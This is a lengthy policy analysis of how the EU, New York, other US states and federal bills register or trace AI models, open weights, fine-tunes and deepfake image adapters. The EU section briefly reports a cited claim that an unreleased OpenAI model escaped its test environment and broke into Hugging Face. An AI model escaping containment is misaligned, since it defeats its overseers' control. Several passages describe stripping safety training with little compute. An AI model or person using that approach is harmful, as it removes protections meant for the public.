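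Developers reserve their computing power well in advance, so the guidelines tell them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before its release, while the developer still has the only copy. Once an open-weight model is released, an official's objection can no longer have much effect.

The notification can be very short. The provider gives its estimate of the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how it made the estimate. It doesn't have to say whether it will publish the weights. A provider who disputes the classification has to disclose more, including benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture and size. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

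Providers cannot avoid classification by pointing to a model's safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that is dangerous without its safeguards still poses a systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages that risk. This rule makes sense for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards.

Providers send their notifications through EU SEND, a confidential document service, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so the public does not see them. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

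Models that a developer keeps for internal research may escape the duty, because the Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In the legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, 张颖 (2026) considers this a structural gap and gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Early notification narrows the gap for models that a developer plans to sell, but it does not clearly help with models that the developer never intends to release.

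### The unpublished list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update the list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. The Commission appears not to have published a list by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether it has classified any open-weight model as a systemic risk.

Some open-weight models probably qualify. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. The Irish research group AIAL notes in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that several Chinese companies had recently released models, some with open weights and a reputation for matching American ones.

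The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must already have some kind of working list, because it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the office had evidently sorted the recipients into two groups. According to 张颖, more than 30 providers received a request, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish all the names.

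The nearest public substitute comes from a separate duty to publish a summary of training data, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, even if the model is open-source. By 7 August 2026, AIAL had found 39 summaries, only one of them from a Chinese provider (MiniMax), and thought that 20 more were missing. Finding the summaries took a lot of manual searching because companies put them in unexpected places, such as a general help page in OpenAI's case.

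AIAL also had trouble telling which models a summary covered. Many providers name one model and leave out its derivatives, and Google covers a whole family with one document. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often show important differences. A central list with one line per model would solve much of this problem, even if each line contained little more than a name and a link.

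The list may also become shorter before it is published, because the Commission can raise the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but in April the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 52, and the Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines this year.

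Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so many of the base models with the most derivatives are not yet fully subject to these rules.

### What open-source providers don't have to do

Below the systemic-risk threshold, the provider of a free and open-source model is exempt from three duties:

1. keeping technical documentation for the authorities;
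2. preparing documentation for companies that build the model into their products;
3. appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The Commission reasons that open models support research and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent.

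The third exemption hinders tracing the most, because it can leave officials with nobody in Europe to send legal papers to. A Chinese developer that releases a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model under an open-source licence needs no representative there, but would need one if the model were closed. The AI Office can still write to the developer's headquarters, but may have little leverage if nobody replies.

All three exemptions disappear when the model poses systemic risk. The provider must then document the model, notify the Commission and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protecting an open-weight model against theft matters mainly before release, because anyone can download the weights afterwards.

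To qualify for the exemptions, a downloadable model must have a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it without paying. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires companies to get extra permission once they have a certain number of users, disqualifies the model. But the licence may require attribution, and it may require people to release derivatives on the same or similar terms. A developer could therefore probably require fine-tuners to name the parent model without losing the exemptions, although many uploaders change the licence label.

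### When a modifier becomes a provider

A developer's own later versions of a model, including quantized, merged and further-trained ones, count as the same model. If Alibaba compresses Qwen, it updates the existing documentation. Anyone else who alters the model may become the provider of a new one. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the guidelines provide a test.

In principle, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute. It chose a share rather than a fixed amount because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model.

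Many modifiers cannot find out how much compute the original took, because its developer has not published the figure. If they can't estimate it either, they use one of two fallback thresholds:

- **For an original with systemic risk:** a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- **For any other general-purpose model:** a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The higher threshold is a hundred times the lower one, so the modifier needs to know how the Commission has classified the original model. The published list should show this.

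The European Commission limits the duties of a modifier that becomes a provider. The modifier must document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. It also needs a copyright policy for that data and, if it is outside the EU, a representative, unless the open-source exemption applies. None of these duties requires an entry in a register. A modifier must notify the Commission only if the original model had systemic risk, because the law then presumes that the altered model has it too. In that case the modifier must also test for and reduce the risks.

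A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's online service may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides such cases individually, and an important factor is who controls the weights. By that test, the thousands of firms that adjust OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers have a good argument that they are not providers. Someone who downloads Qwen and fine-tunes it can't make that argument, because they control the weights.

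### The arithmetic for an ordinary fine-tune

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books, therefore takes:

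6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 700 times below the lower fallback threshold. The table shows how far other fine-tunes would get.

| Size of model | Fine-tuning data | Compute | Share of the lower fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.14% |
| 8 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 14% |
| 70 billion parameters | 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.3% |
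| 70 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | 126% |

Only the last fine-tune passes the threshold, and only because the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute. Suppose the original developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Because the model's size is the same in both calculations, a third of the original compute corresponds to 5 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. The 100 billion tokens in the table are only 2% of that. The same fine-tuning would therefore make the company a provider, with new duties, only if the developer kept its figures secret.

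Companies can sometimes avoid this result by making their own estimate. The guidelines explain how to calculate compute from the hardware used or from the model's design, and they accept an error of up to 30%. Anyone can see how many parameters an open-weight model has, but they often have to guess how many tokens it was trained on.

Most derivatives on Hugging Face would fall far below both thresholds. Simple quantization uses no training compute, and training an adapter on a few dozen pictures uses a tiny fraction of the original model's training compute.

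Merges are harder to classify. A laptop can average two models in a few minutes, but the guidelines count the compute behind all the combined weights toward the merged model's cumulative compute. Read literally, this could mean that someone who merges two large fine-tunes has "used" all the compute that trained the second one and so passed the one-third threshold. The Commission probably didn't intend to make hobbyists providers, but the guidelines don't settle the point.

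### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the rule is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. The clearest case is the removal of safety training that Williams and colleagues describe. Suppose somebody fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on a thousand harmful questions and answers of 500 tokens each. This takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the lower fallback is roughly 1.4 million times higher. The modified model might answer requests that the original refused, but its maker would have no obligations to the AI Office.

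A modifier can also fine-tune a model on answers generated by a much stronger one. This can give the model some of the stronger model's abilities with little compute. If the set of answers is publicly available, the guidelines do not count the compute used to generate it.

The Commission accepts part of this criticism, calling compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines a model's size and training data in one number. It may consider benchmarks later. The Commission had first consulted a pool of outside experts, whose work on classifying models ran until June 2025 and led to six reports, one of them on compute thresholds, according to a page from its in-house research centre (JRC, 2025).

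The Commission gives two main reasons for setting the threshold so high. First, it says that letting most people fine-tune models without a provider's paperwork supports innovation. Second, it argues that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the model's systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should plan for them.

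The argument about foresight is fairly convincing for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, and a developer about to publish weights knows that somebody will try to remove the safeguards, so it should test what the model can do without them. The argument fails below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the original provider has no duty to assess systemic risk either. If someone makes a dangerous fine-tune of a mid-sized open model, neither they nor the original provider may have to examine it.

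Lowering the one-third threshold would not fix this. A fine-tune that removes safeguards may need far less compute than one that teaches a model Finnish, so any threshold low enough to catch the first would also catch the second, along with a large share of the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives that appear on Hugging Face every day. The Commission's principle, whether a modification significantly changes a model's capabilities or risk, is a better test than compute, and the guidelines describe the one-third figure only as indicative. But the modifier is the first to apply that principle, and few people who remove safeguards will declare themselves providers.

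In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would meet the criterion, which it described as "primarily forward-looking". It expects more to do so as people use more compute to modify models. For now, fine-tuners can use the rule mainly to confirm that they have no duties under this chapter.

### When the original developer excludes Europe

A developer outside the EU is the provider if it offers its model on the EU market, even free of charge. Uploading the model to a public site for download in the EU counts as offering it, and the uploader, not the site, is the provider. If the developer supplies the model only outside the EU and a customer then builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is normally still the provider of the model.

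The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU market in a "clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover the use of its model in products meant for the EU. If a company then brings the model into the EU inside its own system, that company becomes the provider of both the model and the system.

Suppose a developer in Singapore supplies a model to customers in Asia under a licence that forbids its use in the EU. The Ghent firm gets a copy through one of these customers and builds TopFive on it. The firm now has to publish a summary of training data it has never seen and, unless the open-source exemption applies, document training it did not carry out. The exemption is unlikely to apply, because the Commission doesn't consider a licence that bans use in the EU free and open-source. If the model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to notify the Commission and assess the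 dangers of a model it may not understand well.

This rule at least gives the AI Office a company within reach, but it also lets a developer with no European customers avoid its duties by adding a sentence to its licence. If the developer then uploads the model to Hugging Face, where Europeans can download it, the guidelines do not explain whether that sentence is enough or whether the developer must also block European downloads.

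The exclusion can also get lost as people alter the model and pass it on. The Ghent firm might download a fine-tune labelled Apache 2.0, a licence that allows use anywhere, without knowing that the original developer had excluded Europe. The firm could then be the model's legal provider even if it had never heard of the original developer.

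## Frontier developer registration in the United States

In Europe, the Ghent firm could become the legal provider of a model it had only downloaded. New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), puts its duties on whoever trained the model, not on a company that merely brings it into the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 1428 requires the largest developers to file their details with the state, which is probably as close as American law has come to the registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023.

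### Who files, and what they file

Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the duty falls on a "large frontier developer". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is large if it, its parent companies and its subsidiaries together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

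The revenue test leaves out some developers that officials might want to know about. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and publish the weights without having to file. The investors' revenue would not count unless one of them controlled the company.

Under section 1428, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains:

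1. the developer's name and every other name under which it does business;
2. the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
3. its main owners, which for a privately held company means everyone who holds at least 5% now or held that much in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one only holders of 50% or more;
4. three contact people for official inquiries.

New York's list includes companies but no models, an approach known as entity-based regulation. A developer must renew its statement every two years, when a frontier model changes owner, and when the information in the statement changes materially. Publishing weights under a licence does not transfer ownership, and releasing a new model does not change a statement that does not list models. A company could therefore release five open-weight models in a year without updating its statement.

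The new office that runs the register, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, could fill this gap by requiring developers to list their models, or the base models those are built on. It sets the form and may ask for further information. It must publish the names of developers that have filed, but not their contact details.

Section 1428 forbids a developer to operate without filing a statement, but the filing is a registration, not a licence. The office has no stated power to reject a complete statement, even if it considers the model dangerous.

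*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a report on its website before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Every three months, large developers send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. For open weights, these summaries may be more useful than the register because, like the EU's early notification, they could alert officials before release.

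### Costs and penalties

The department funds the office by charging large frontier developers proportionate shares of the cost of administering the law, although section 1428 does not specify whether the shares are based on revenue or something else. Because so few companies share the cost, each one that files has a reason to report a competitor that has not filed.

A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to file.

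The attorney general has a stronger sanction. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law), a large frontier developer that fails to transmit a required document may have to pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Wiley's lawyers read the required documents as including the disclosure statement. Still, most developers would probably worry more about being in the news as the one large AI company missing from a short official list.

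### A firm that runs downloaded Chinese weights

Suppose a debt-collection agency in Buffalo downloads a Chinese developer's open-weight model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and runs it on its own servers to write letters to debtors. The agency operates a frontier model in New York, but it has not trained one, so it is not a frontier developer and does not have to file. This would be true even if it had a billion dollars in revenue and sent a million letters a month.

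The penalty clause is worded more loosely. It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without a current disclosure. Taken alone, those words could include the agency, but a court would very probably side with it. The act does not define a large frontier model, and the clause concerns disclosures "required by this section", which only large frontier developers must make. The phrase "large frontier model" may be left over from the original act, which Morrison Foerster's lawyers report defined large developers by compute until the amendment substituted the revenue test.

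The Chinese developer's position is different because the act defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes publishing weights very well. If the developer were Alibaba, whose revenue is far above $500 million, the office could argue that offering the model for download in New York was deployment there and that Alibaba had to file. The EU's guidelines address uploads aimed at Europe, but the act does not settle whether a page that anyone in the world can open counts as deployment in New York. Collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou might also be hard.

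If Alibaba refused, the Buffalo agency could keep using the model, because New York has no equivalent of the ban on using unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed. Such a ban would have been the state's best way to pressure a foreign developer. A smaller Chinese company with $200 million in revenue would not have to file.

The register also would not help officials warn other users if researchers found that the model invented debts. China's algorithm register and the EU database have the same gap.

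### A firm that fine-tunes

Fine-tuning is harder to classify because the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold includes compute from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a Manhattan bank fine-tunes the same Chinese model on loan contracts, using 10²¹ FLOP. The total is still above 2 × 10²⁶, so the bank's version is a frontier model.

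Whether the bank is a frontier developer depends on whose compute counts toward the threshold. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach it. The bank itself used a hundred-thousandth of that amount, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

A stricter official could argue that the original training run counts toward the threshold, no matter who carried it out. But that reading would make everyone who fine-tunes a frontier-scale model a frontier developer, which the legislature is unlikely to have intended. The bank would have to register, and even a student with no revenue would have to publish a transparency report for each version and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

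The natural reading has its own gap. One company might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publish the weights, and an unrelated company might spend another 6 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which makes it a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10²⁶. On this reading, the model therefore has no frontier developer, and nobody has duties for it. California's definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, use almost the same words and seem to have the same gap. The New York office has broad rulemaking power and could say how to count compute when two companies share the training, but it can't add people whom the act leaves out.

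Removing a model's safety training takes so little compute that it would not change the result under either reading of the definition. If someone then used the altered model in an attack that killed people, the original developer might have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning about it. But the developer of an open-weight model could easily never learn that the attacker had used its weights.

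### California and Illinois

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The three state laws use the same $500 million revenue threshold (KPMG, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the main areas where the laws overlap, and does not include registration.

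| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the largest developers register? | No | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Unclear |
| Must they have an independent audit? | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Is academic research at universities exempt? | No | Yes | No |

SB 53 has no counterpart to New York's disclosure statement, according to Morrison Foerster. Developers have 15 days to report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state may first hear officially from a developer after something has gone wrong. This matters little for a company such as OpenAI, whose address is well known, but it could matter for a newer developer with few public dealings.

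Illinois is harder to classify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's alert, refers to a "state disclosure requirement" that begins on 1 January 2027, a year before the duties on safety frameworks and audits. This could mean a standing entry like New York's, or only reports to a state agency about incidents and risks. The audit requirement is more clearly new, since Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other American jurisdiction has one. An auditor who had to examine a developer's safety practices could ask what it tests before publishing weights, which New York's four items do not cover.

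New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, whereas California's has no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit may give New York's law a better chance of surviving a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. But the developer of an open-weight model could use the same limit to dispute whether the law applies, since it may not know or choose where people download its files.

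### The White House exemption

The federal government has no register of AI developers. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that President Trump's administration was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The administration has since moved towards checking the most advanced models before release. In August the White House issued a testing framework that exempts American open-weight models.

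The exemption followed a dispute in July. Masnick (2026), a Techdirt blogger critical of restrictions on open models, recounts that the administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models amid alarm about Chinese ones. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, did not sign.

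There is a reasonable industrial argument for the exemption. If American developers had to wait for tests while Chinese developers published freely, more people would build on Chinese weights, and American officials would know even less about the models in use. But as a safety rule, the exemption reverses McKernon and colleagues' advice to check open models more strictly because nobody can control them after release.

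Exempting models by nationality also requires deciding which country a derivative comes from, and many large American open models started from Chinese weights. If the exemption depended on the company's nationality, an inexpensive fine-tune could turn a foreign model into an American one. If it depended on where the original weights came from, officials would need to know each model's lineage.

### Three bills in Congress

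*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal bills as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much a developer must do before release.

**The MONITOR Act** is a licensing bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Approval before release suits open weights if American law can reach the developer. A laboratory in Beijing could still upload its weights to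 a Chinese site without US approval, and the Buffalo agency could download them unless the law also bound users or hosts.

Hashim and colleagues judge that **the SAFE AI Act** would go furthest. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet official safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research.

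The outline announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) would also give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. An emergency order would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. When several parties have modified a model, a court would have to decide which of them counts as the developer. If the original developer remained liable for every fine-tune, few companies would publish weights. If the last person to alter the model were liable, the victim would have to find that person, and a register of frontier laboratories would not help.

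**The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding of the three. Its current version, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and six members of the House introduced the first version on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, from model cards to independent audits. The June draft counted only companies with revenue above $50 million as frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. With that floor, the law would not cover an individual fine-tuner, however compute is counted, or a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold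 anything.

Neither Transformer's comparison nor the sponsors' announcement for the SAFE AI Act mentions a public register or a rule for modified models. A regulator that evaluates or licenses models would have to keep records of them, so MONITOR and SAFE would probably produce something like a register. It would list the models that developers submitted and, like New York's, would miss derivatives unless the regulator asked about lineage.

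None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so New York's register would survive all of them. This may change in negotiations. The July version of FRONTIER aimed at uniform national standards, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a separate Senate draft that would override state AI laws. Congress could therefore abolish the only filing duty that clearly exists in the United States and not create another.

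Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, developers could publish weights until the end of 2028, subject only to the emergency powers.

### The case for a short list

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier. This focus has several advantages. The biggest developers tend to reach new and dangerous abilities first, they have lawyers who can handle the paperwork, and a small office can get to know each of them. It also leaves students and small firms alone. A short list is unusually easy to check, since a journalist can compare it with the companies that sell frontier models and notice who is missing. China's list has thousands of entries, so its regulator can't check it this simply.

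The political climate also favours registration. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models before the political mood changed. It finds an emerging consensus on a milder measure, publishing safety frameworks. A registration filing with a name, an address and a list of owners fits comfortably within that consensus.

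A short list of registered companies covers a dangerous ability only while no other developer has it. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are months behind the best closed ones. Suppose the gap on hacking tasks were six months. If a closed model became able to break into hospital networks in January, its registered developer could refuse such requests and report misuse. By July, an open-weight model could have the same ability, and its developer's revenue might be too small for New York's register. Within days, somebody could publish a version with its safeguards removed.

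Compute thresholds may make this worse. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, and a follower can train on a leading model's outputs, so an open model that catches up may fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The register would then list the leader but omit the follower, even if every company required to register had done so.

A short list can still be useful for those six months. If the leading developer's quarterly risk summary described the January model's abilities, the New York office could share it with other agencies, and hospitals could patch their systems before the open version arrived. The disclosure statement, however, does not describe what the model can do. If the gap shrinks, agencies and hospitals will have less time to act.

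Extending the register to smaller developers would help only a little. It would cover the company that made the July model, if it were willing to file, but not the person who removed the safeguards. To reach that person, the register would have to cover everyone who publishes a derivative, or the sites that host derivatives would have to do the checking.

### The First Amendment

Licensing weights also raises a First Amendment problem. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking until an official approves. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

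The best precedent for this objection is a case from the 1990s, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision carries less authority than people often give it.

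A defender of licensing can reply that weights differ from source code, which programmers can read, because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers and most people download weights to run them. Researchers do study weights directly and share them to support their findings, so the difference is one of degree. But courts have allowed restrictions on code because of what it does. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted the program's function. A rule against publishing models that can design a pathogen could rest on the same reasoning.

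A statute that let officials hold back a set of weights indefinitely would be much easier to challenge in court than one with a deadline and a defined list of dangers. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and submit to prompt court review. Congress could also license only the sale of access to a model, but the rule would then not cover open weights at all.

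Registration is on safer legal ground, though less safe than it appears. In 1945 the Supreme Court reversed the punishment of a union leader who had given a speech in Texas without first obtaining an organiser's card. Although the state had no real discretion to refuse the card, the Court held that Texas could not require people to register before such a speech. Section 1428 similarly bars a large frontier developer from making a model available for copying until it has filed. New York could answer that its rule regulates the business of very rich companies, applies regardless of what a model outputs and requires only plain facts. Most judges would probably accept this.

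Courts might be less willing to accept a register of everyone who uploads a fine-tune than a register of frontier developers. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets and treated anonymity as part of freedom of speech. That decision could help a hobbyist who publishes adapters under a pseudonym resist giving the state a name and address, but it would not help a company that already trades under its own name.

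## Image-model add-ons for sexual deepfakes

Most hobbyists who publish adapters under a pseudonym do no harm, but some publish adapters that make an image generator depict a particular real person, usually a woman and often for pornography. The result is a deepfake, a realistic synthetic picture, video or recording of somebody who never posed for it. A register of developers would list the base model's developer, who is well known in these cases, but miss the pseudonymous hobbyists who publish these adapters.

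### Counting the files

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people. The researchers began with Civitai, a host that specialises in image models and lets uploaders tag their files. They collected every file tagged "Celebrity" after an initial check showed that nearly all of them were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of real people.

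The researchers found 34,439 files, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024, or about 430 times each. Four in five of the files were adapters. Uploaders added almost 2,400 files in December 2024.

For a second count, the researchers took 15,349 of the more popular variants of two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They read each name and description and judged that about 2,080 variants were for depicting identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and only 197 were on Hugging Face. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one person with a "Celebrity" file had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

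Not all of the 34,439 files are pornographic. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and fewer than 0.5% "nude" or "nsfw". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many uploaders avoided explicit labels to stay within the host's rules, but they could not check because, for ethical reasons, they generated no images. The total also depends on uploaders' own tags and leaves out files that people never shared publicly.

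Only 2,804 accounts had published a "Celebrity" file. Half of them had published just one, while a single account had published 975. Users could tip uploaders through the site, but tips for all these files came to roughly $1,500, so few uploaders can have done it for the money.

### Newer counts

By May 2025 the total on Civitai had grown to at least 50,000, according to data that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich gave to the news site 404 Media (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). That is close to what the December 2024 upload rate would predict.

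There is no later count of the whole supply, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied what people made and shared on one anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. It identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. Forum users had also shared links to 1,451 model variants that their publishers described as sexual. Of these, 864 were adapters for depicting a specific person, and 98.6% of those adapters were for depicting female celebrities.

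About 56% of the pictures and videos depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of this rise is because one marketplace in the earlier studies allowed only deepfakes of celebrities. The exact share is also uncertain, because Cui and colleagues used an automated classifier that was right 88% of the time in a test on 100 images. But they found nearly three times as many requests for deepfakes of ordinary people as of celebrities, which also suggests that most targets were not celebrities.

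Registering or removing add-ons made to depict particular people may miss some sexual deepfakes, because newer generators can alter a picture of someone without an add-on for that person. A student who makes a fake nude of a girl at school may have used only a general-purpose model, or one add-on that works on everyone.

### What a register would have shown

| Register | Would it show the base model? | Would it show the add-on or its maker? |
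|---|---|---|
| China's two filing systems | Only as part of a public service | Not if the maker only shares files |
| EU database of high-risk systems | No | No, because making sexual images is not a listed use |
| EU notification of general-purpose models | Only above 10²⁵ FLOP | No, because an adapter takes far less than a third of the original compute |
| New York's frontier register | No, because it lists companies | No |

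A complete list of base-model developers would have given officials names they already had. Using a commercial detection tool to estimate which generator had produced each item, Cui and colleagues attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also found that a few models produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos. This concentration could help a regulator decide which developers to question about safeguards before their next release. However, Wan's developers report that they filtered inappropriate material out of the training data, and other people fine-tuned the model to produce it anyway.

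Recording which base model each adapter was built on would not help much either, because the adapter introduces the harm. Tracing a Flux adapter to its base model leads to Black Forest Labs, which had no part in making the adapter.

A register of everyone who publishes a derivative would in principle include the owner of the account with 975 files, but that person would have had strong reasons not to send the government a name and address. So the duty would fall mostly on people like the painter who trains an adapter on her own watercolours. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the technique has many legitimate uses and that adapters often circulate as separate files without the base model.

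China's rules work better once somebody turns a file into an app, because the operator must then register or submit a filing. But officials still had to look for illegal apps that undress people, a target of the 2025 campaign, because operators don't send the authorities a self-assessment for a service that will certainly be refused.

### What the hosts and payment companies did

The largest change so far came from companies that process card payments. Civitai's rules had banned suggestive pictures of real people but not models that could make them, so a model complied as long as its sample images weren't suggestive. In May 2025 the site banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*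 reports that Tensor.Art, another host, then restricted both celebrity models and pornographic ones and called the restrictions temporary.

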